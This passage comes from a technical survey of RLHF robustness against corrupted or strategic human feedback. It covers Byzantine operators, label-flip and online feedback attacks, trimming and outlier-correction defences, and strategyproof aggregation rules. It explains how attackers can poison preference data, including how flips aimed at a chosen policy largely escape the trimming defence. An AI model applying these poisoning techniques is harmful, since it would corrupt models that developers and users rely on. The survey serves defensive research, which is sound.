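Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that a learner can't get the same protection by pooling the data first and then applying a robust method. For any such learner, there is a situation in which its error exceeds β/(8(1 − β)) more than 5% of the time, even though a perfect rule is available. With β at 0.2, that threshold is about 3%, and collecting more labels doesn't lower it. The adversary is the same whether or not the data is pooled, so the difference comes entirely from the record of who supplied which data.

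The proof lets Byzantine operators choose their items, so they can concentrate on one subject. If the learner assigns items at random, they can't do this, and simple pooling works better. Suppose 20% of operators are Byzantine and always choose B, while honest operators prefer A 73% of the time. A gets 58% of the pooled votes. But if honest operators prefer A only 61% of the time, A's share falls to 49% and the pooled majority is wrong. If the learner kept a separate record for each operator, it could easily distinguish those who never choose A from those who choose it 61% of the time.

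Adding operators can't replace getting more labels from each one. Suppose a subject comes up once in every 400 labels, and 100 operators give 100 labels each. The 80 honest operators give about 20 labels on that subject, and the 20 Byzantine operators can match them by giving one false label each. The learner can't tell an honest operator who saw the subject once from a Byzantine operator who lied about it once. With ten times as many operators, the labels are still tied, with about 200 true and 200 false. If the original operators give 10,000 labels each instead, every honest operator judges the subject about 25 times, and the learner can see that most operators agree about it.

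Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, for any number of operators, there are cases in which the error exceeds β/(8*n*) more than 5% of the time. With β at 0.2 and 100 labels per operator, this bound is 0.025%, far below the 2% in the table, so their results don't establish how much damage is unavoidable. They cite related results on distributed estimation and optimisation in which damage of order β/√*n* can't be avoided.

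### Keeping a record

Engineers should therefore record which operator gave each label, and a code is enough in place of a name. If they store only the prompts, answers and verdicts, they can't compare operators later, even if they discover that some were sabotaging the work.

The record is most useful when each operator gives many labels. If Ouyang and colleagues' 40 contractors had divided the 33,000 prompts equally, each would have ranked answers to about 825. Users who vote on a chatbot's answers may cast only a few votes each. With four votes per user and β at 0.2, the second term of the simplified bound is 0.1, no matter how many users vote. Konstantinov and colleagues also assume that all operators give the same number of labels, so their theorem doesn't directly cover a system with a few very active accounts. The guarantee also no longer holds if one person opens enough accounts to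 form a majority.

The result assumes that all honest operators draw their items and labels from the same distribution. Without this assumption, more labels may only make honest differences look more like sabotage. If the honest operators are evenly split between two views, the Byzantine operators can again give one side a majority. With enough labels from each operator, the learner then discards the other half of the honest operators.

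## What can be guaranteed when a policy is trained on corrupted comparisons?

A learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy if an adversary corrupts only a small share of the comparisons, the comparisons cover good behaviour well, and the true reward follows a simple formula. In this section, robustness mostly means a limit on the policy's shortfall, which is how much less true reward it earns than a good target policy. The methods below pool all the comparisons without using the operators' identities, so some shortfall can remain however much data the learner collects.

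### From scores to policies

A reward model that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy, because training pushes the policy towards the few answers that the model badly overrates. The worst errors tend to occur on kinds of answers that few comparisons cover. A pessimistic learner allows for this by keeping a range of plausible scores for each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range. Suppose answer A scores 2 points above a reference answer, give or take 0.2, and answer B scores 3 points above it, give or take 2. An ordinary learner picks B for its higher estimate, but a pessimistic learner picks A because A is worth at least 1.8 and B may be worth only 1.

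If the true scores lie within the ranges, the true score of the pessimistic learner's choice is at least the bottom of its own range. That is at least as high as the bottom of the best policy's range, since otherwise the learner would have picked the best policy. The choice therefore falls short of the best policy by at most the distance from the best policy's true score to the bottom of the best policy's range. This limit doesn't depend on uncertainty about bad behaviours, so the comparisons need to cover good behaviour but not everything else.

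### Trimmed likelihood

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) combines pessimism with a fit that discards suspicious comparisons. The adversary reads the whole data set and can then change both the recorded behaviours and the labels, in any way, in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the behaviour, so learning the reward means learning the weights.

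The learner first robustly estimates how much each feature varies between the compared behaviours. It uses this estimate to put the features on a common scale and filter out extreme values. Without this step, an adversary could dominate the fit with a single invented comparison between two wildly different behaviours.

Next, the learner looks for the weights and the subset of comparisons that fit each other best, where the subset must contain a fraction 1 − ε of the data. Searching every subset would take too long, so the learner alternates between dropping the fraction ε of comparisons that are least likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to the rest. It stops when the fit barely improves.

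In a small example of one round, answers differ only in how many correct facts they contain, and the reward is that number times an unknown weight. In six comparisons, the answers differ by one fact, and the answer with more facts wins four. In the other four, they differ by three facts, and the answer with more facts wins all four. The best-fitting weight is 1.07. An adversary then flips two of those last four labels, which lowers the fitted weight to 0.10. With ε at 20%, the learner must drop two of the ten comparisons.

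| Recorded winner | Comparisons | Probability at weight 0.10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has three more facts | 2 | 57% | Keep |
| Has one more fact | 4 | 52% | Keep |
| Has one fewer fact | 2 | 48% | Keep |
| Has three fewer facts | 2 | 43% | Drop |

Refitting to the other eight gives a weight of 0.95, close to the original 1.07. At that weight the two dropped labels have a probability of only 5%, so the next round drops them again and the procedure stops.

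The result can depend on the starting weight. Mandal and colleagues start from zero, where every comparison is equally likely, so the first choice of what to drop is arbitrary. If the learner happened to drop the two true labels from the three-fact comparisons, refitting would give a weight of −0.36. At that weight the true labels look the least likely, so the learner would drop them in every later round, and its final weight would imply that people dislike correct facts. The theorem addresses this by requiring a great deal of data, good coverage and a small ε. Under those conditions, it bounds the error at any point where the procedure might stop.

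Trimming also does harm when nobody has attacked. On the original ten comparisons, the learner would drop the two in which the answer with fewer facts won, even though they were honest and were the only evidence that the weight was moderate. The remaining eight all favour more facts, so the fitted weight would rise to whatever limit the engineers had set.

### The worst case in a confidence set

When coverage is good in every direction, the trimmed estimate is close to the true weights and the learner can train a policy on it directly. Otherwise, very different weights may explain the comparisons almost equally well. Mandal and colleagues then keep a confidence set, which contains every choice of weights whose average log-likelihood is within ζ of the trimmed estimate's. For behaviours that last *H* steps,

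$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt{d}+(\text{a term that shrinks as the data grow}).$$

More data removes the second term but not the first, so the set never shrinks to a single point while ε stays the same.

The learner chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across the weights in this set. It uses a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In practice, it searches the set for the weights under which the best policy improves least on the reference, then trains a policy on those weights. Each step of the search requires training a whole policy with an existing algorithm that tolerates corrupted records.

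The number of training runs depends on what that algorithm returns. If it returns only a policy and its estimated value, the learner has to change the weights at random and retrain each time to find which direction lowers the value. The number of runs then grows as $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$, which is 100 billion for one step, ten features and an ε of 1%, ignoring constants. Mandal and colleagues also designed an algorithm that estimates the average features of the policy it finds. Those averages give the direction immediately, so the search needs far fewer runs and has a better guarantee.

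### Three kinds of coverage

The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the behaviours that matter. Suppose the features of an answer are accuracy, politeness and length. If all the compared answers are equally polite, the comparisons contain no evidence about the value of politeness. Uniform coverage, the strongest condition, then fails, but the two weaker conditions can still hold if the target policy is as polite as the compared answers.

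The table shows how the shortfall grows with ε under each of the three conditions. The figures omit factors that depend on the number of features, the number of steps and the quality of coverage, and they apply when there is enough data to make ordinary sampling error negligible.

| Condition | What it requires | Growth of the shortfall | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | The compared behaviours differ noticeably in every combination of features | Nearly linear in ε | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
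| Low relative condition number | In every combination of features, the target policy varies at most a fixed number of times as much as the compared behaviours | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | The comparisons cover the target policy's average features well | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The "nearly linear" rate includes a factor of $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is about 8.6 when ε is 1%. At that level of corruption, the strongest condition hardly improves on the √ε rate, and its advantage appears only when corruption is much rarer. With the ε^(1/4) rate, halving the shortfall requires cutting corruption to a sixteenth of its level. The √ε result for comparisons needs the second condition as well as the third, so it isn't simply a better result under a weaker assumption.

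Coverage becomes more demanding when several agents learn together. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* studies comparisons that carry a separate label for each agent's preferences. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The paper measures failure by adding up what each agent could gain from such a change. For example, if two cars meet at a junction and the equilibrium is that one waits while the other goes, the learner needs data on that arrangement and on what happens when either car alone deviates from it, but not on both deviating at once.

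With this coverage the total possible gain is of order √ε times the number of agents, and with uniform coverage it is nearly linear in ε. Both procedures need an impractical amount of computation. The paper therefore gives a faster algorithm for a looser goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a shared random plan that no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore. This algorithm has the same √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

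### An outlier term for each comparison

Trimming either keeps a comparison or removes it. Bukharin and colleagues developed a gentler method, R3M, that gives each comparison its own correction $\delta_i$. The probability of the recorded label becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})+\delta_i\big).$$

A large $\delta_i$ accounts for a surprising label as an outlier without changing the scores. Since corrections could account for every label this way, the method adds a penalty of μ for each unit of correction. This ℓ1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of the correction rather than its square, and it leaves most corrections at exactly zero.

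For given scores, the best correction has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i=\max\big\{\log(1/\mu-1)-\big(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})\big),\,0\big\}.$$

Suppose the recorded winner scores 3 points lower than the loser. In ordinary training, this label would have a weight of 0.95. If μ is 0.5, the correction is 3, which cancels the gap and reduces the weight to 0.5. If μ is 0.2, the correction is about 4.4 and the weight is 0.2. The method caps the weight of every comparison at μ. A false label still has some influence, so many false labels can mislead the learner.

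Bukharin and colleagues' theorem bounds the error in the scores, not the policy's shortfall. For a finite list of *M* prompt-answer combinations, *n* comparisons and *s* outliers, the squared error is at most proportional to (*s* + *M*)/*n*. If *s* is no larger than *M*, the error is of the same order as with clean data. As the data grows, the error falls to zero if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. For example, if *s* is the square root of *n*, 10,000 comparisons contain 100 outliers (1%) and a million contain 1,000 (0.1%). But if outliers remain 1% of the data, *s*/*n* stays at 0.01 and the bound doesn't fall to zero. The bound also covers only the kinds of pairs that people compared, so it doesn't limit how far the model may overrate an answer that nobody compared.

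The theorem doesn't show that R3M is better than ordinary training, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. The theorem sets the penalty, which caps the weights, at 1 on the scale used here. No weight exceeds 1 anyway, so every correction is zero and the learner fits the scores exactly as it would without R3M.

In one set of experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons generated from a known reward. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels on the pairs whose true rewards differed most, which is the closest of their tests to deliberate sabotage. The table shows each policy's reward as a fraction of that achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. Each cell lists ordinary training first and R3M second.

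| Robot | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but results varied a lot between runs. It did not prevent the collapse at 25%, where all three robots earned about a quarter of the achievable reward or less.

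Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO and trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2 on two public collections of human comparisons. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the answers. The R3M model beat the starting model 64% of the time in dialogue and 62% in summarisation, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary DPO. A simpler method trains once, discards doubtful comparisons and trains again. It beat the starting model 63% of the time in summarisation but only 55% in dialogue, and required twice as much training.

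These gains came from the original data, which nobody had deliberately corrupted. R3M gave a nonzero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones. The share that R3M flags is not a reliable count of wrong labels, because the dialogue data came from HH-RLHF, whose estimated noise rate is far higher than 1.2%. R3M again did better than DPO in tests with added label flips, but those flips were random rather than adversarial.

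### Attacks on a learner that keeps asking

The methods described so far use a fixed data set. A learner that collects comparisons during training can request the ones it is unsure about, but an adversary can also adapt its answers to those requests. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues attacked a learner that compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference many times and converts the share of wins into a score. The attacker leaves the answers unchanged when the behaviour fits the policy it wants to teach, and otherwise replaces them with the answers a worthless behaviour would receive.

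One test of this attack used a grid of 121 squares with five possible actions. Moving right earned the most, 0.8 on average, and moving down earned the least, 0.2. Under attack, the learner came to move down almost everywhere. The number of behaviours the attacker had to interfere with grew more slowly than the total number of behaviours, because the learner soon settled on the policy the attacker wanted and tried the alternatives less often.

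Their defence assumes a cap on how many answers the attacker can change for each behaviour, unlike a corruption budget *C*, which covers the whole run. The learner raises every observed share of wins, low shares the most. With 100 answers and a cap of 10, for example, it raises a share of 50% to about 54.5%. This keeps the behaviours in the same order but makes the learner more likely to retry one whose share an attacker may have lowered.

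In the paper's test, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an undefended learner with no attack. But the attack was extremely weak. According to the paper's formulas, the learner asked for about 8 trillion simulated answers for each combination of square and action, and the attacker could flip fewer than one in a million of them. If 1% of operators were Byzantine, they would supply 80 billion of those answers. Asking for more answers wouldn't help, because the number of false ones would rise in proportion.

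### A budget for the whole run

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* proves a limit on regret when the adversary has a fixed corruption budget *C*. The learner runs *K* episodes, each a complete attempt at the task, and gets one comparison with a fixed reference after each. Regret is the total shortfall over all the episodes. The paper judges a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction *q* of outcomes, so setting *q* to 1 gives the ordinary average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

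$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{q}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa q},$$

where *d* is again the number of features and κ measures how strongly people's preferences respond to differences in reward. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the damage from corruption.

The method limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons about unfamiliar behaviour, where a false label would move the estimate most. Suppose the limit on a comparison's influence is 0.1. A familiar behaviour with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets full weight, while an unfamiliar one with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. Because every comparison has the same limit, *C* flipped labels can shift the estimate by at most *C* times that limit. A lower limit gives more protection but slows learning from honest answers about unfamiliar behaviour, so the method sets the limit based on *C*.

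This learner is optimistic, unlike Mandal and colleagues' pessimistic method, and acts on the most favourable reward in its confidence set. If a behaviour turns out worse than predicted, the next comparisons give evidence of that. A learner with a fixed data set cannot discover its mistake because it gets no new comparisons.

The second term determines what happens in the long run. If the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the comparisons, then *C* = ε*K* and the term becomes $d\varepsilon K/(\kappa q)$, which grows in direct proportion to the number of episodes. Dividing the whole bound by *K* gives the average loss per episode:

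$$\frac{d}{\kappa\sqrt{qK}}+\frac{d\varepsilon}{\kappa q}.$$

The first part disappears as *K* grows and the second stays the same. The table uses *q* = 1 and *d*/κ = 1.

| Episodes | Flips | Sampling term | Corruption term | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
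| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 |

A fixed budget might describe a hijacked account that engineers close after a week. A constant fraction better describes Byzantine operators who keep working as long as everyone else, and the guarantee then always allows some loss. No better proof could remove all of this loss, because an adversary who keeps flipping 1% of the labels can permanently turn a 50.5% preference into 49.5%. The unavoidable loss here is small because the two options are almost equally good.

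Corruption does more damage when a policy is judged by its worst outcomes. Judging by the worst 5% multiplies the sampling term by about 4.5 but the corruption term by 20. An adversary can aim its flips at the behaviours that determine those rare outcomes.

The experiments used a task with nine possible policies and four outcomes, judged by the worst 20%. The adversary flipped 20 of 6,000 labels, using four strategies. When the learner knew how its actions led to outcomes, the protected method's average regret was about 2,600 to 2,700. A version that allowed for corruption but didn't adjust the weights had about twice as much. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had less regret than the protected method because it had a narrower confidence set and so explored less. But when the adversary could flip 80 labels, the true reward fell outside that narrower set at some point in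 all ten runs, so the third version's low regret was not guaranteed.

### DPO with a limit on flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* applies trimming to DPO without trying to identify the false labels. Yang, Xu and Lai showed that flipping a label shifts the gradient of a simple policy by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two answers' features differ but not on which answer the label favours. The learner can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do. If the adversary may flip up to *C* labels, the learner removes the *C* comparisons where a flip could do the most damage and trains on the rest.

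The guarantee limits how far the trained policy can be from the one DPO would have learned from honest labels. The two can differ because some flips survive trimming and because trimming removes honest information. Suppose two of ten comparisons have an impact of 2, the other eight have an impact of 0.5, and the adversary can flip two. Without a defence, the flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.4. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.125. However, the paper's general limit on the shift from removing two comparisons is 0.5, so the total limit is 0.625, which is higher than the limit without a defence.

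That total always exceeds the limit for an undefended learner, so the general formula doesn't prove that trimming helps. Trimming helps if removing the comparisons does much less damage than the formula allows, which is plausible when the data contain many similar comparisons.

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The researchers used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to compare each policy with one trained on the original labels.

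| Attack | Method | Difference from the honestly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-impact comparisons | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| | Reduced weight for high-impact comparisons | 0.064 |
| | Trimming | 0.018 |
| Steers towards a chosen policy | DPO with a penalty for moving from the starting policy | 0.130 |
| | Reduced weight plus the penalty | 0.123 |
| | Trimming plus the penalty | 0.118 |

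Trimming worked very well against the first attack because the adversary had flipped the comparisons that trimming removes. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, it reduced the difference by only 9% compared with the penalty alone. An adversary who knows about the defence would presumably choose the second kind of attack. When fewer comparisons were flipped, the defences sometimes did more harm than the attack, because they discard or discount honest comparisons even when nobody has corrupted the data.

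### The distance from language models

Most of these guarantees require a reward or policy that is linear in fixed features, but a modern language model learns its features as it trains. Mandal and colleagues note that their search for the worst case requires the best achievable reward to be a convex function of the weights, and that rewards without this property will need new proofs. According to the multi-agent paper, no suitable robust fitting method is known for more general reward functions.

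Even for linear rewards, the guarantees become weak when there are many features. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 represents text using 4,096 numbers. With that many features and a single step, the first term of Mandal and colleagues' ζ is 384ε. Once ζ reaches 0.69, the confidence set must include the possibility that all answers are equally good, because treating every comparison as a coin toss gives an average log-likelihood of −0.69. The pessimistic learner is then no longer guaranteed to improve on its reference policy. This happens when ε reaches about 0.18%, or roughly 290 corrupted comparisons in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. The formula is a worst-case limit, and real learners may do much better.

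Engineers also have to know how much corruption to expect. Mandal and colleagues' method takes ε as an input, while the online methods and robust DPO need an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the learner discards or discounts more honest feedback than necessary. R3M doesn't need a count, but engineers still have to choose its penalty. Bukharin and colleagues chose theirs by how well the resulting policies performed. In the robot experiments they could measure performance against the true reward, which isn't available when the only evidence comes from operators who may be Byzantine.

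Coverage is equally hard to check because it depends on how the target policy behaves, and engineers don't have that policy yet. A language model can also produce answers unlike any that people compared, particularly after long training. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model reduces this risk, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

The experiments are still far from a test of deliberate sabotage in a large language model. Mandal and colleagues ran simulations in a grid world, and the two online methods used small artificial tasks. The main robust DPO experiment used real human comparisons, but its policy was linear in 384 text features, and tests of small nonlinear policies were only preliminary. Of these methods, only R3M had experiments that trained a full language model, and the flips added to that model's data were random.

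## What if an operator lies to get its own way?

Under ordinary RLHF, an operator can often gain influence by exaggerating. Some rules for combining feedback remove this incentive, but usually by ignoring how strongly people feel. In this section, a "robust" rule is a strategyproof one, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

Someone who wants a chatbot to favour one political party might misreport comparisons about politics but has no reason to misreport comparisons about cooking. Engineers can deal with self-interested operators like this one without detecting their lies, by ensuring that lying doesn't help them get what they want. That doesn't work on a saboteur, who wants the model to be bad and is content with any lie that makes it worse.

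### Exaggeration and the median

Suppose five operators say how long a typical answer should be, and they want 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 words. If they all answer honestly, the average is 400. If the fifth operator instead claims to want 1,600 words, the average becomes 600, which is the length that operator wanted. The others then have a reason to exaggerate too.

The median is also 400, and as in the meeting-place example, exaggerating doesn't move it. The standard source for this property is Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness*. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. Under the median, no group can lie together in a way that benefits every member. To raise the median, the group needs help from someone who doesn't want it higher.

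Without single-peaked preferences, an operator can sometimes get a median it likes better by lying. For example, an operator might like 600 words best and 300 second best, but hate 500. If the other four want 200, 300, 500 and 600, reporting 600 honestly makes the median 500, but claiming 200 makes it 300.

Operators don't give a number when they compare answers, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. Someone who prefers detailed answers 73% of the time can triple the fitted score gap by choosing them 95% of the time.

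### An accidental voting rule

Operators can also gain by lying about answers that nobody wants. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that engineers end up with this rule even when they don't intend to choose a voting rule.

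Suppose five operators compare four answers in every possible pair. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. One of those two lies by reporting that A is worse than both C and D.

| Answer | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

B now gets the highest score, although A still beats B by three votes to two. The liar told the truth about A and B and changed only the comparisons with C and D.

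Some people may misreport their preferences to correct a result that serves them badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. A low-income student could counteract this by ranking every answer about the grants above the others, even when it is a bad answer.

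Whether such a lie helps the operator also depends on how the trained model uses the scores. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied a model that chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities set by their scores, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If the model faces the same mix of questions as in training, the lie about A and C backfires, because the model picks C over A more often when those two come up. They proved that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this setting if every operator always chooses the answer they prefer. If honest operators sometimes choose the answer they like less, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, each of them gains by doing so less often, and the more they exaggerate their preferences this way, the more they gain.

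### One operator against nine

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, examines what a single self-interested operator can do to a trained policy. Each of *k* operators judges *n* comparisons that they did not choose. An operator's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's *d* known features, and the weights differ between operators. A liar invents false weights and judges every comparison as an honest person with those weights would. The learner's objective is to maximise welfare, the operators' average true reward.

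Two examples in the paper show how an operator can gain by lying under existing methods. In both, the first operator cares only about the first of two features. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. This operator gets B instead of A by pretending to dislike the second feature. The lie works both when the method maximises total reward and when it maximises the reward of the worst-off operator.

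A liar can do far more damage through a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine of ten operators care only about accuracy and the tenth cares only about mentions of a certain product, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares how many headings an answer has. The learner accepts weights up to 9, and the tenth operator pretends to have a weight of 9 on headings and no other interests.

| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Headings | True total reward | Total after the lie |
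|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 90.9 |

The learner chooses B. The liar gains 0.1, and the other nine lose a total of 90. More data doesn't help, because the learner has estimated the reported weights correctly. The attack works because the honest operators' weights are small compared with the largest weight allowed. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 9, A would score 810 and the lie would fail.

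### The price of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with *k* operators, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. That is 10% for ten operators and 2.5% for 40.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. The theorem covers rules that involve no chance and let voters rank the options in any order. If such a rule is strategyproof, either it always picks one particular voter's favourite, which makes that voter a dictator, or at most two of the options can ever win.

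To apply this to RLHF, the paper treats voters as operators and options as answers. An operator's reward is 1 for their favourite answer, just under 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so it must be one of the two kinds.

Both kinds of rule can do badly. Suppose the dictator likes A best and B nearly as much, while the other nine operators like B best and put A last. The dictator's choice, A, gives a total reward of about 1, while B would have given almost 10. A rule that always picks from the same two answers does even worse when everyone's reward for both is close to zero.

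For rules that involve chance, the paper's appendix relies on a generalisation of the theorem. In the appendix's version, a strategyproof rule must pick randomly among dictatorships and "duples", which are rules restricted to two fixed options. The appendix then considers a case with many more answers than operators, where each operator has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Dictatorships never pick the shared answer, and duples rarely do because there are so many answers. A strategyproof rule therefore nearly always picks an answer that at most one operator likes, and gets about 1/*k* of the best possible welfare.

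This argument leaves out some strategyproof rules. For example, a learner could pick an operator at random and then toss a coin between that operator's two favourite answers. Lying can only replace one of those favourites with something worse, so the rule is strategyproof, but it is not a mixture of dictatorships and duples. In the appendix's case, it picks the shared second choice half the time. With ten operators, it gets about 55% of the best welfare instead of 10%. The appendix's example therefore doesn't establish the 1/*k* limit for every rule that uses chance, though the limit may still be correct, since this rule gets only about 10% if each operator has two private favourites above the shared answer.

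### Random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues don't recommend a single rule, but they study random dictatorship closely. Under this rule, the learner picks an operator at random and does what that person would want, either once for the whole system or again for each question. An operator's report matters only when the learner picks them, and in that case they do best by telling the truth. This remains true if some operators are more likely to be picked than others, as long as the chances don't depend on their reports.

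The paper proves that a single model that answers with some randomness can give every operator the same average welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the engineers like. Engineers therefore don't have to store a separate model for each person. The proof assumes that preferences are linear in fixed features and that the engineers know which questions the model will be asked.

If rewards are never negative, random dictatorship achieves at least 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, which matches Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit. Each operator has a 1/*k* chance of getting their favourite answer, which they like at least as much as the answer best for the group. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to tossing a coin between two answers, and they proved that the worst-case loss on that measure is unbounded.

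Suppose nine operators each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the tenth gains 10 from B and nothing from A. B is better, with a total of 10 against 9. Random dictatorship picks A 90% of the time, for an average total of 9.1. That is 91% of the best total, but less than the 9.5 a coin toss would average. The rule does badly here because it gives every operator's preference the same weight, however strong it is.

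This may be rare in practice. The paper tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In all four, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. But it still left some of the 2,387 people who compared language-model answers worse off than random choices would have.

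### The median of the fitted weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/*k* limit by restricting which problems the learner may face. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, finds the weights that make each operator's comparisons most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). It then puts a range of plausible weights around each estimate. For every combination of weights from these ranges, it takes the median across operators for each feature. It chooses the policy with the best worst case across these medians.

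In the example with the headings, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for the other two features, so the learner chooses A and the lie achieves nothing. But taking a median for each feature doesn't by itself make a rule strategyproof. Suppose answer A has 2 units of accuracy and 2 of humour, and answer B has 3 of accuracy and none of humour.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on humour | Reward from A | Reward from B |
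|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 10 | 4 | 28 | 30 |
| Operator 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Operator 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 | 15 |
| Median weights | 5 | 4 | 18 | 15 |

The learner would choose A, but operator 1 prefers B. If operator 1 claims not to care about humour, the median weight on humour falls to 0. A's score drops to 10, and B wins with 15.

The lie helps operator 1 because getting more accuracy means giving up humour. The paper rules out such trade-offs by assuming that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, which is a box with one dimension for each feature. The learner can then raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. In this example, it could offer 3 units of accuracy and 2 of humour together, and operator 1 would have no reason to hide their liking for humour.

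With a box, the best policy pushes each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. Each feature is then decided by a separate majority vote in which only the sign of an operator's weight counts. The cases behind the 1/*k* limit don't fit in a box, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. Real features often conflict in the same way. For instance, more detail usually makes an answer longer, so an operator who likes detail but not length may gain by lying about one of them.

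The method is exactly strategyproof if the learner knows the reported weights. When it has to estimate them from comparisons, errors can flip the sign of a median, so a lie may still help a little. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that an operator can gain is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where κ is larger when the operator's comparisons cover the available policies less well. The comparisons have to cover every policy, not just good ones, because a lie might lead to any of them. Operators may still exaggerate to protect a sign from estimation errors. The paper argues that this does no harm, since it pushes the estimate in the direction the operator really wants.

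If all operators are truthful, or follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the welfare shortfall is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from estimation error. Adding operators reduces the first term but increases the second unless each operator also gives many more comparisons. If κ* is 1, the second term is no larger than the first only when *n* is at least *k*³. For 40 operators, that means 64,000 comparisons each, while Ouyang and colleagues' 40 contractors ranked answers to about 825 prompts each. The factor of *k* may be too pessimistic, because the proof adds up every operator's estimation error, and a median can't move further than the largest of them.

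The first term has a more serious problem. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as *k* grows, but this happens only if the two are equal in the population. Suppose 60% of people give humour a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −2. The median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many operators take part. The learner would maximise humour although people on average would be better off without it. Like random dictatorship, the method can therefore let a mild majority override a minority that feels strongly.

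### Payments and reputations

Engineers can also try to give operators an incentive to be honest. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun et al., 2024) does this with payment rules. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, such schemes often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

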